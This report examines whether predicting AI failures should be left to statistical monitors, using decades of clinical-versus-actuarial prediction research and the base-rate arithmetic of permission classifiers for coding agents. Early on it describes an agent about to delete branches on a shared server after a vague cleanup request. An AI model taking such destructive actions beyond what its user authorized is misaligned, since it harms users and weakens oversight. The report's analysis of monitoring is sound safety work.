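# Should predicting AI failures be left to statistical monitors rather than human judgment?

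## What it means to predict an AI failure

Predicting an AI failure means estimating, before any harm occurs, how likely an AI system's output or action is to go wrong. A person can do this by reading an answer before relying on it or by approving an action before it runs, and a program can do it too. The choice between the two is an old question in psychology. Since the 1920s, researchers have compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, and the rules have usually matched or beaten the experts. The American psychologist Paul Meehl framed that comparison in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, and his framework applies to AI monitoring with little change.

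Coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's machine, offer a simple case. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's internal log in which a user asked its agent, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project where programmers work on changes before merging them. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by matching a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Someone or something has to allow or stop such a command before it runs. In Claude Code's manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user gets a prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews the action instead. Recent versions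 start in auto mode unless the user changes the setting.

Deleting those branches would count as a failure even if the command worked exactly as written. A failure is an output or action of an AI system that is wrong, harmful or outside what its user authorized, and one of these can occur without the others. A chatbot that misdates a battle is wrong but does little harm, while accurate instructions for making a poison are harmful. If the branches really were dead, deleting them may hurt nobody, but the user never agreed to it. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from a nonprofit coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, bases the need for monitoring on the stakes of an action, how easily someone can undo it and how much freedom the agent has. It classes deleting data as irreversible and writing a résumé as low-stakes.

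Prediction has to come before the harm, though how long before varies. A permission check has access to the whole proposed command but none of its effects. The benchmark *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses a stricter definition, giving the monitor only the steps that come before an agent's first openly unethical one. A monitor that waits for the unethical step detects the failure rather than predicting it. In one case, an agent running university admissions publishes criteria, revises the weights in a rubric and discusses how well applicants fit with particular faculty members. These steps are each defensible alone but together prepare the selection of favoured candidates.

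Explaining a failure is also a different task from predicting it. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for finding the step that caused a run to go wrong. In a test reported in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), none of five small open language models identified the failing step more than about 22% of the time. This poor result doesn't show whether the same models could have given a useful warning beforehand. A monitor can stop the branch deletion without explaining why the agent misread the request or proposing a better command. Likewise, an engineer who can explain every past failure may have no special skill at spotting the next one.

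A human monitor is a person who judges whether an AI system's output or action should be trusted or allowed to go ahead. A statistical monitor is any automatic procedure that turns recorded data about an AI system into a failure score or an allow-or-block decision. This report uses "statistical" loosely, because some of these procedures involve no statistics in the ordinary sense.

### Collecting information and combining it

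Meehl separated two activities that the word "judgment" runs together. One is collecting information, such as interviewing a patient or looking up who uses a branch. The other is combining it into a prediction. Either a person or a machine can do each of them, which gives four arrangements:

| | A person combines | A fixed procedure combines |
|---|---|---|
| A person collects | A developer asks colleagues whether they need the branches, then decides | The developer fills in a checklist (shared? merged? backed up?) and a formula turns the answers into a score |
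| A machine collects | The developer reads the agent's log and decides | A classifier reads the log and allows or blocks the command |

People tend to forget the top right cell. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its 30 items came from social histories and psychiatric examinations, and some required a lot of interpretation, such as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic" character. Clinicians supplied those impressions, and the scale then added them up with fixed weights.

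Replacing a human monitor with a classifier is a move from the top left cell to the bottom right, so it changes both who collects the information and who combines it. Meehl compared only ways of combining information. The objection that software cannot notice what an experienced engineer notices is about collecting it, so the objection may be right without contradicting Meehl's book.

Collecting information and combining it are not always clearly separate. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, ask whether an overall impression of a case is an input to a formula or already combines information, and they point out that nearly every input to a statistical model involves some human coding. For example, a developer who ticks a box marked "looks risky" has arguably both recorded an input and combined several observations into a judgment.

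A fair test of whether a person or a formula combines information better must also give both the same information. In most of the studies that Dawes and colleagues reviewed, the expert had either the same data as the formula or all of that data and more. They knew of no study in which the formula had all of the expert's data and some of its own. AI monitoring does not fit this pattern well. Some monitors use a model's internal activity, which a person cannot take in, while the developer may know things about the project that appear in no log. Each side then has information the other lacks. Dawes and colleagues found such comparisons especially hard to interpret, because either side could do better by having better data or by using its data well.

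### Judgment, mechanical rules and language models

Clinical judgment means combining the available information in one's head. The name comes from psychiatry and psychology, but a loan officer and a programmer answering a permission prompt use it too. Mechanical combination means using a fixed procedure that always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Grove and Meehl include fitted equations, plain counts of favourable factors and any computer program with exactly reproducible output, whether or not its predictions are the best the data allow.

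An actuarial rule is a mechanical rule that bases its predictions on how often each outcome occurred in past cases with the same features. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives the example of a tax credit with a fixed income threshold, which is mechanical but not actuarial because nobody derived the threshold from past outcomes. An actuarial rule for the branch deletion would calculate how often users regretted earlier deletions of shared branches that followed vague requests.

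Many of the newer monitors are language models with written instructions to look for dangerous behaviour, and they are hard to classify. They are mechanical in Grove and Meehl's sense, at least when the operator fixes the model version and turns off the random sampling that makes answers vary between runs. But they are not actuarial, because the underlying general-purpose model was trained mostly on text, and a monitor built from it by instructions alone contains no count of how often similar commands ended badly. If it gives a command a 90% chance of being dangerous, that figure is closer to an opinion than to a rate. Recht remarks that machine learning, now called AI, is actuarial prediction, which is a fair description of systems trained directly on outcomes but not of these monitors.

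An operator can turn the checker's score into a rate. Suppose the checker has scored thousands of past actions whose outcomes are known, and 30 of every 100 actions it scored near 90% proved dangerous. The actuarial prediction for the next action with a score near 90% is then 30%, and the score is one more input to a table. This step requires records of outcomes, which are missing when a monitor blocks an action, because nobody sees whether the action would have done harm. *Man vs Model of Man*, a paper on improving expert forecasts, raises a similar difficulty about psychologists at a suicide prevention centre, who learn outcomes only irregularly and do not know how common the outcome is among their callers.

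### Kinds of monitor and measures of success

Most research on statistical monitors covers four kinds. An uncertainty estimate is a measure of how likely a model's answer is to be right, taken from the model's own outputs, such as the probability it gave to the words it chose. A learned failure predictor is a separate model trained on records of another system's successes and failures. One example is the "assessor" in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which predicts success on new tasks from ratings of what each task demands. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. The probes in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) make their prediction before the model has written anything. A permission classifier is an automatic check, usually a language model, that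 allows or blocks an agent's proposed action in place of a person.

Several metrics measure different aspects of how well any of these works. One is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed rates. If a monitor is calibrated, events it assigns a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. A monitor can easily be calibrated and still be useless. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, a monitor that assigns every action a 0.1% chance of danger is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones.

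AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well scores separate failures from successes. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two failures have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three successes have scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The failure has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every score would not change the AUROC, because the order of the scores would stay the same, but it would change the calibration.

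A monitor that has to allow or block also needs a threshold, and its errors at that threshold come in two sorts. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, define them in the usual way:

- The miss rate is the share of real failures that the monitor lets through: missed failures divided by all failures.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags or blocks: false alarms divided by all harmless cases.

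A stricter threshold usually lowers the miss rate and raises the false-alarm rate. Yang and colleagues tested 22 language models as monitors and found that, across most of them, models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates.

### What the base rate does to an alarm

Neither rate tells a user how seriously to take an alarm. That depends also on the base rate, which is how common failures are among all the cases monitored. Take a monitor with a miss rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the figures that Anthropic published for Claude Code's permission classifier, and let it check 100,000 actions. (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, produced a much higher miss rate, so the 17% is best read as an illustration.) If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, there are 100 dangerous actions. The monitor catches 83 of them and misses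 17. It also flags 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless actions, which is about 400. Of roughly 483 alarms, 83 are real, or about 17%. The match with the 17% miss rate is a coincidence, as other base rates make plain:

| Dangerous actions | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 41,500 | 8,500 | 200 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
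| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 2% |

The last column is b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f], where b is the base rate, m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When failures are rare, false alarms make up most of the denominator.

The top row matters because benchmarks often resemble it. Yang and colleagues paired each of their 1,505 cases of misbehaviour with a benign one, so half of their cases are failures. That is a sensible way to measure miss and false-alarm rates, but a monitor whose alarms are nearly always right on such a test may raise 98 false alarms in every 100 when deployed. Meehl and Rosen (1955) addressed the same problem in psychological tests in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* reports that they had noticed colleagues tended to confuse the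 chance of a sign given a diagnosis with the chance of the diagnosis given the sign. In the example with 1 dangerous action in 1,000, the chance of an alarm given a dangerous action is 83%, while the chance of a dangerous action given an alarm is 17%.

Plain accuracy is also misleading here, because it counts a deleted database and a needless interruption as equal errors. A monitor that never raised an alarm would make 100 errors in those 100,000 actions and be right 99.9% of the time. The monitor with the 17% miss rate makes about 417 errors and is right 99.6% of the time, but it stops 83 dangerous actions. The second monitor is the better choice if preventing one failure is worth more than about five false alarms. If only 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, preventing one failure has to be worth more than about 48 false alarms.

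### The argument for replacement

As Recht stresses, Meehl never proposed to do away with clinicians. The argument for leaving AI failure prediction entirely to statistical monitors requires much more than Meehl's finding, because it depends on all five of its premises. Someone who rejects only the fourth, for example, could still want automatic monitors for most cases and people for the rest.

1. *Given the same information, mechanical combination is at least as accurate as human judgment.* This is Meehl's claim of 1954, about people predicting what other people will do.
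2. *Predicting AI failures is a problem of the kind where that claim holds.* Recht lists the conditions: a small set of possible outcomes, data that a machine can read, and scoring by the average over many cases. A choice between allowing and blocking a logged command seems to qualify. The claim also relies on future cases resembling past ones, which is less certain when developers keep replacing the models.
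3. *Good enough statistical monitors exist.* A company that has to screen commands today needs an actual monitor, with a miss rate that it can live with at the stakes and base rate it faces.
4. *Human monitors have no useful information that the statistical monitors lack.* If the developer knows that a colleague still needs one of those branches, and the log does not show it, the two are no longer working from the same information.
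5. *Accuracy is what monitoring is for.* Accuracy here has to include the costs of the different errors. Even so, a person's approval may serve other purposes, such as making someone answerable for the deletion, and a program could predict better than that person without serving them.

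## The record of formulas against experts

Nearly a century of evidence bears on the first premise, that combining information by formula is at least as accurate as human judgment when both have the same information. It begins with a parole scandal in Illinois. In 1926 inmates killed a deputy warden during a prison escape, and police then found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole. The governor appointed a commission to examine the parole system. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) describes how one of its members, the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, came to build a score for predicting who would break parole. Burgess was not a statistician, and he sat in on a colleague's course to brush up.

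### Burgess's parole score

Burgess took 21 facts from each man's record, scored each one 0 or 1 and added up the points. The facts included age, type of offence and work record, and some that few people would defend today, such as nationality and a "social type" like hobo or ne'er-do-well. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) reprints the resulting table for 1,000 men. Of the 68 men with 16 or more points, 1.5% violated parole, compared with 76% of the 25 men with 2 to 4 points.

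Prison psychiatrists had also sorted the men into likely successes, likely failures and doubtful cases. The usual comparison is of hit rates, meaning the share of each kind of prediction that proved right:

| | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Score, success predicted from 7 points up | 76% | 69% |
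| Score, success predicted from 10 points up | 86% | 51% |

The third row comes from Meehl's 1954 book, in a passage reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, and the fourth comes from Recht. Both rows follow from the table that Schuessler reprints, though they seem to contradict each other. With the cut-off at 7, 681 of the 890 men predicted to succeed did succeed, and 76 of the 110 predicted to fail did fail. With the cut-off at 10, the figures are 520 of 603 and 202 of 397. At 10 points, the score matches or beats both psychiatrists in both columns. At 7, it is somewhat worse than they are at predicting success and much better at predicting failure.

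The accounts also disagree on other details. Grove and Meehl say there were 3,000 parolees and three psychiatrists, and call the 1,000 in Meehl's book a slip, since Burgess took 1,000 men from each of three prisons. They also say that expert opinion decided which facts counted as favourable. According to Schuessler, Burgess gave a point for any category whose violation rate in these same records was below average. If so, Burgess tested the score on the same men whose outcomes he had used to build it, which makes a rule look better than it is. The psychiatrists also had an advantage, because they could set aside doubtful cases while the score had to cover every case.

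The psychiatrists were also fairly easy to beat. About 28.5% of the men violated parole, so anyone who predicted success for all 1,000 would have made 285 errors. Using the score gives 243 errors with the cut-off at 7 and 278 with it at 10. These counts treat all errors as equally serious, but they show how little the 21 facts helped to predict what any individual would do. Ohlin and Duncan made the same calculation in 1949 for 22 published tables of this kind and found that the tables cut errors by an average of only 16%.

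The Illinois tables also went out of date. Schuessler reports that when Hakeem checked a 1938 version against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940, violation rates had dropped at every score, by about 13% on average. The ranking of the men could still have been useful, but the stated risks were too high. Ohlin's remedy was to adjust the table every year, using the violations of men who had just finished their first year on parole.

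In one early test, the human forecasters had information that no official file contained. In 1934 Ferris Laune asked several prisoners for their hunches about the parole prospects of 150 inmates they knew. By 1950 Ohlin and Lawrence could compare 110 of those hunches with the outcomes. The hunches did slightly worse than Burgess's method, and neither did much better than assuming the overall rate for everybody.

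### Meehl's twenty comparisons

By 1954 Meehl had found 16 to 20 studies comparing actuarial predictions with clinicians' predictions, depending on how strictly one defines a fair comparison. In all but one, the actuarial predictions were about as good or better. Grove and Meehl later reclassified the exception as a tie because its reported statistics were overstated.

A typical study compared predictions of first-term grades for 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota's arts college in 1939. A clerk put each student's school rank and aptitude score into an equation that the psychologist Theodore Sarbin had fitted to an earlier class. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, had those two numbers as well as interest and personality tests, an eight-page form on topics such as hobbies and magazines in the home, and an interview with the student. For women, the correlation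 between predicted and actual grades was 0.69 for the counsellors and 0.70 for the equation (1 would be perfect). For men, it was 0.35 for the counsellors and 0.45 for the equation. Meehl treated the study as a tie, but Grove and Meehl later called the difference for men significant.

In another study, 14 counsellors interviewed 543 new students for up to an hour each before predicting their grades. Eleven did worse than a two-variable equation, and the other three did better by margins too small to be significant. At Harvard in 1936, three members of the freshman dean's office predicted the grades of 100 students with the help of recommendation letters and personal statements. One did better than the equation and two did worse, all by small margins.

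The largest gap came from the 1941 scale for electroshock therapy, which used 30 items supplied by the hospital's own clinicians. The scale put about 81% of 343 patients in the right outcome category, and the psychiatric staff about 45%, as calculated from Grove and Meehl's figures for each category. A smaller study more clearly separated collecting information from combining it. Skilled readers of case files rated several factors in each case, and a crude formula combined their ratings into predictions that correlated 0.52 with the clients' progress in 47 new cases. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the same files, their predictions had no validity and did not agree with one another.

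Nearly all the studies Meehl reviewed predicted success in training or school, return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. Sarbin had already drawn a more general conclusion in favour of statistics, but Meehl wrote that it was not yet warranted.

### The two meta-analyses

The book prompted many more comparisons. Dawes, Faust and Meehl counted nearly 100 in a 1989 article in *Science*, and the pattern had held. Grove and Meehl write that, before their own count, the actuarial method had done better than experts in roughly three fifths of comparisons and equally well in the other two fifths.

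Most people now cite a meta-analysis by Grove and four colleagues, published in full in 2000. They looked for every study in English since the 1920s that predicted human behaviour or a health-related outcome both by human judgment and mechanically, and found 136, containing 617 comparisons. They left out studies in which the two methods made predictions about different people, including some in which the experts could decline hard cases and the formula could not. They also left out studies in which each method had information that the other lacked, but accepted those in which the expert simply knew more than the formula, as was usual in this literature.

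Grove and colleagues took the median difference within each study, converted it to a common scale, and treated anything under 0.1 as a tie. In the middle of the range, 0.1 is the difference between hit rates of 50% and 60%, or between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. Recht describes the cut-off as about five percentage points, which is right only near the ends of the range, where the conversion stretches small differences. For example, hit rates of 90% and 95% also differ by about 0.1 on the common scale.

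By this standard 64 studies (47%) favoured the mechanical method, 64 were ties and 8 favoured the experts. Summaries vary because the proportions depend on what counts as a substantial difference and on how one analyses the studies. The 2000 paper gives a range of 33% to 47% for studies in which mechanical prediction was substantially better, and 6% to 16% for those in which the experts were. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* gives the low end, roughly one third. Meehl wrote in his preface to the 1996 edition of the book that no more than 5% of the studies favoured the clinician, which is slightly too low even on the most favourable count, since 8 of 136 is 5.9%. The average advantage, about 10% in accuracy, is the same in all these versions.

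Ægisdóttir and colleagues published a second meta-analysis in 2006, limited to predictions by mental health practitioners. They took 92 effect sizes from 67 studies across 56 years of research. In a stricter set of 48 effect sizes, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than practitioners. Their advantage was 17% for predictions of violence or crime.

| | Grove and colleagues (136 studies) | Ægisdóttir and colleagues (48 effect sizes) |
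|---|---|---|
| Rule better | 47% | 52% |
| About equal | 47% | 38% |
| Expert better | 6% | 10% |

Both teams drew on the same older literature, so their results are not independent confirmations. Still, the teams used different rules for choosing studies and got much the same answer.

The experts' experience and years of professional training made little or no difference in the Grove analysis. The experts did worse relative to the formulas when the data included a clinical interview, although people who say that a formula misses something often have the interview in mind. The kind of formula mattered more. Equations with fitted weights did better than plain sums of raw scores. Formulas that let one fact change the meaning of another seemed to do better still, but almost all of that advantage came from a single large study, and without that study it was about two percentage points.

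Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where experts did better, but the eight studies that favoured the experts shared no subject, profession or other obvious feature. They attributed these results to chance and to the extra information that experts often had.

### Objections to the record

In some of the best-known studies, the experts were doing work close to their daily jobs, with college counsellors predicting grades and hospital staff judging their own patients. This partly answers critics who say that the experts were poor representatives of their professions or were doing unfamiliar work. Meehl shared the concern, remarking that nobody should take the guesses of "an otherwise undescribed Bavarian physician" as a fair sample of clinical judgment. A stronger objection is that averages hide the best experts. Only five of Meehl's studies scored each clinician separately, and someone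 who comes first out of 14 may just have been lucky. Researchers would have to test the same people over further rounds of prediction to find out. An employer would then still have to identify the good ones and have enough of them, which would be hard for a company that has ordinary users approving commands all day.

Some studies also measured outcomes poorly. In the electroshock study, the psychiatric staff predicted how well each patient would do, and the hospital's therapy staff later judged how well the patient had done. Grove and Meehl infer that the predictions probably influenced the judgments, which would have raised the psychiatrists' hit rate, but the scale was still more accurate. Some early researchers, however, gave formulas an advantage by testing them on the same people they had used to fit them. In Meehl's view, this was partly offset because many other formulas used weights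 chosen by judgment, and a proper fit would have improved them.

The average advantage is modest, and about half of the Grove studies are ties. This counts against the claim that experts are useless, but it is consistent with the premise that the rule is at least as accurate. Grove and Meehl score ties for the formula because it usually costs less. Meehl argued in 1986 that it was unethical to charge a patient or the taxpayer ten times as much for a less accurate forecast. That argument works when the expert is there only to make a prediction. A counsellor who interviews a student may do some good apart from forecasting grades, and the studies did not measure that.

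*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that differences between rules and doctors in diagnosis probably come from different thresholds for calling a case positive. A cautious doctor may therefore miss fewer illnesses than the rule without being any better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. Similarly, moving the cut-off for the parole score in Burgess's table from 7 to 10 points changes its hit rates but not its ranking of the men. Comparing rules and experts at a single threshold can thus lead readers to confuse caution with accuracy.

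Grove and colleagues excluded studies in which only the experts could decline to judge difficult cases, so their totals provide little evidence about how well a person does when deciding the clear cases and handing over the rest.

### Judgment with a checklist

Most of the experts in these studies combined information however they liked. Since the 1990s, psychologists who assess the risk of violence have had an alternative called structured professional judgment. The evaluator works through a fixed list of risk factors supported by research, rates how far each is present and relevant to the case, and decides the overall level of risk. With an actuarial tool, the evaluator uses a similar list but adds up the ratings and looks up the risk in a table.

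The gap between experts and formulas mostly closes when the experts use a checklist. Palo Alto University summarises the main reviews. In a 2008 survey of 113 studies, Guy found that structured judgments predicted about as well as actuarial scores, particularly when the prediction was the evaluator's overall rating rather than a sum of the items. Singh, Grann and Fazel reached a similar result in 2011 from 68 studies of 25,980 people. In 2012 Fazel and colleagues again found no reliable difference between the two kinds of tool, in 73 samples with 24,827 people. Neither kind was very good at identifying dangerous individuals. On average, 41% of people classed as high risk by the tools for violent offending went on to offend violently, compared with 9% of those classed as low risk.

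A study described in Palo Alto University's *When Assessing Sexual Violence, Guided Clinical Decision Making Can Outperform Algorithms* followed people for ten years after treatment. Structured ratings predicted new sexual violence about as strongly as actuarial scores did.

Actuarial tools and structured judgment do not always tie. *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage* (Ryland, Burghart and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 studies of tools that police officers use, covering more than 256,000 people in nine countries. Actuarial tools did better than structured judgment, although the pooled AUROC for all the tools was only 0.67. Police officers have less time and training for this work than forensic psychologists do, which might explain why actuarial tools had an advantage here.

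Unaided judgment still predicts less accurately than risk tools. In a preregistered 2025 meta-analysis, Viljoen and Goossens collected 31 studies, covering 45,673 judgments, that compared risk tools directly with unstructured judgment. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better, even after the researchers accounted for the risk of bias in the studies. So a good part of the experts' disadvantage seems to come from considering different things in different cases, which a checklist prevents. A person who glances at each of an agent's commands before approving it is using something much closer to unaided judgment than to structured judgment.

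This newer literature also reports higher accuracy when a tool's designers help write the study, a bias that readers of AI benchmarks should recognise. Singh, Grann and Fazel found in 2013 that the accuracy reported in such studies was about twice as high as in independent work. None of the 25 studies by designers disclosed the conflict of interest. Ryland found the same tendency in the police tools but did not report a twofold difference.

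Overall, rules rarely lose to experts, often tie and sometimes win by a lot. They matched or beat the experts in 128 of the 136 Grove studies, often when the experts had more information. This is good support for the first premise when the alternative is unaided judgment, provided that somebody has tested the rule on new cases and keeps it up to date, as Illinois learned to do with its parole tables. When the alternative is a trained person with a good checklist, the evidence supports a tie more often than a win for the rule.

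## Why a rule with the same information does better

The experts in most of these studies knew at least as much as the formula, so a lack of information cannot explain why they rarely beat it. Part of the explanation is mathematical. When predictions are scored by their average accuracy, the best prediction for cases with the same recorded facts depends only on how often the outcome occurs among them. The rest is psychological, because people weigh the same facts differently from one case to the next and often weigh them wrongly.

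### Recht's derivation

Recht adapts a standard argument that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Suppose a forecaster has to predict whether an AI system will succeed at each of N tasks. Task i has a record xᵢ of its features, such as its subject and length. The forecaster makes a prediction pᵢ between 0 and 1, and the outcome yᵢ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A scoring function S(p, y) assigns a penalty to each prediction, and the forecaster's result is the average penalty:

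Average score = (1/N) Σ S(pᵢ, yᵢ), summed over all tasks

The next step is to group the tasks that have the same record. A rule cannot tell these tasks apart, so it makes the same prediction, pₓ, for all of them. Let nₓ be the number of tasks with record x, and qₓ the share of them that succeed. The sum over tasks then becomes a sum over groups:

Average score = Σ (nₓ/N) [qₓ S(pₓ, 1) + (1 − qₓ) S(pₓ, 0)], summed over all records x

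Each pₓ appears in only one bracket, so the forecaster minimizes the total by minimizing each bracket separately. The only information about the tasks in each bracket is their success rate qₓ, so the best prediction for a group depends only on that rate and the scoring function.

A common scoring function is the Brier score, (p − y)². With it, the bracket becomes q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero when p = q, so the best prediction is the group's success rate.

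Other scoring functions lead to different predictions, but these are all based on the same rate. If only the number of correct predictions matters and 70% of a group succeeds, the forecaster should predict success every time, which will be right 70% of the time. Predicting success for a random 70% of the group, to match the rate, would be right only 58% of the time. If letting a failure through is five times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to block every action in any group with a failure rate above one in six.

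### When a judge's variation helps

The derivation assumes that cases with the same record get the same prediction. People do not work like that, and the Brier score can measure what their variation costs. Take a group of tasks of which 70% succeed. A rule that always predicts 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, where lower is better. A judge predicts 0.9 for half of the tasks and 0.5 for the other half. The judge's score depends on whether the two halves really differ:

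| Actual success rates in the two halves | Rule: always 0.7 | Judge: 0.9 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 80% and 60% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90% and 50% | 0.21 | 0.17 |

In the top row, the judge varies the predictions for no good reason and incurs a penalty of 0.04. In the bottom row, the judge has noticed a real difference and easily beats the rule. In the middle row, the two do equally well because the judge put the tasks in the right halves but doubled the real difference between them. Judgment beats the rule only when the variation in its predictions carries enough information to outweigh the exaggeration.

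A judge who wins this way has information that the record lacks. Someone could add it to the record, even if only by noting which half the judge put each task in. The rule could then use a separate success rate for each half. It would match the judge's 0.17 in the bottom row. In the middle row it would score 0.20, slightly better than the judge, because it would use the real rates of 80% and 60%.

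However, the derivation finds the best predictions once all the outcomes are known, whereas a working rule has to estimate the rates from past cases. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no facts allow more than two million different records, and he had 1,000 men in each prison, so he could not look up a separate rate for each record and added up points instead. A person who knew all the rates could also do as well as any rule by quoting them. Recht writes that statistical rules are more accurate than clinical intuition "almost by definition". That is true of an ideal rule, but the crude formulas that people actually use are not more accurate by definition. Explaining why they do so well requires looking at how people combine information.

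### Copying the judge

A person who sees the same case twice will often judge it differently, because of tiredness, boredom or whatever came just before. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, measured how much this inconsistency reduces accuracy, using ratings that Meehl had collected. Each of 29 clinical psychologists had read 861 psychiatric patients' personality-test profiles, each made up of 11 scores, and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted an equation that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores, without using the patients' diagnoses. The equation weighted the scores as the psychologist usually did, but without the inconsistency.

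Of the 29 copies, 25 agreed with the diagnoses better than the psychologists they were modeled on. When Goldberg fitted the copies on half of the patients and tested them on the other half, they still did better in 86% of the comparisons. When he fitted them on only a tenth, they did better in 72%. The gain was small, though, with an average correlation with the diagnoses of 0.31 for the copies and 0.28 for the psychologists.

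Pooling opinions worked better. The average rating of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses. A copy of this average did no better, presumably because averaging had already cancelled out the psychologists' random errors. But pooling requires every psychologist to read every case. An actuarial formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best psychologist.

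Copying a judge is attractive mainly because it requires no record of outcomes. A company could fit a model to thousands of a developer's past approvals without knowing which of the approved commands did harm. But the model would also copy any mistaken belief that the developer applied consistently.

### Equal weights and random weights

The success of these copies might mean that experts have sound principles and apply them unevenly. The psychologist Robyn Dawes doubted this. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports a test that he and a colleague, Corrigan, had made of the idea. They put the variables in each data set on a common scale and fixed only the direction in which each one counted, so that higher past grades, for instance, always raised the predicted grade. They then drew the weights at random, 10,000 times for each data set. They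 also tried giving every variable the same weight. The table shows the correlation of each method's predictions with the actual outcomes:

| What they predicted | Judges | Copies of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
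| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values set by an experimenter's formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights did about as well as the copies on the whole, so the judges' weights seem to have added little beyond the right directions. Equal weights beat the judges and their copies every time, and beat fitted weights in three of the four data sets that allow the comparison. The judges' figure of 0.19 in the fourth row is unreliable because it covers only 23 students.

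Fitted weights can predict worse than equal weights because a small sample makes them unreliable. According to Dawes, an equation needs 15 or 20 cases for each variable before its fitted weights do better on new cases. Wrong weights also reduce accuracy less than one might expect. If X and Y are unrelated and have equal variance, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though their weights are reversed.

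Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing what to look at and bad at combining that information. He cited a 1972 study by Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded several features of each and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but an equation that used the doctors' own codings did.

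In one study that seemed to favor human judgment, Libby asked 43 loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time on average, and models built to copy them were right 72% of the time. But when Goldberg put the financial ratios on a more suitable scale, 72% of the models did better than the officers they copied, so the result depended on how the analyst prepared the data. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

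A simple sum needs variables that each point the same way whatever the values of the others. A higher test score rarely makes a student look worse, but the meaning of one feature of a computer command can depend on the other features. Overwriting a file may destroy someone's work, or restore it if the new contents come from a backup. An equal-weight rule that counted overwriting as a danger sign would misjudge the restoration unless its designer had added a variable for backups.

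### The lens model

The lens model, named after an idea of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, separates the different reasons why a judge falls short. It uses two equations with the same inputs, one fitted to the outcomes and the other to the judge's predictions. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the judge's accuracy r, the correlation between predictions and outcomes, as:

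r = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

- Rₑ is predictability, the correlation between the outcomes and the equation fitted to them.
- Rₛ is consistency, the correlation between the judge's predictions and the equation fitted to those.
- G is matching, the correlation between the two equations' predictions. It is high when the judge's weights resemble the right ones.
- C is the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge makes good use of something that the equations miss.

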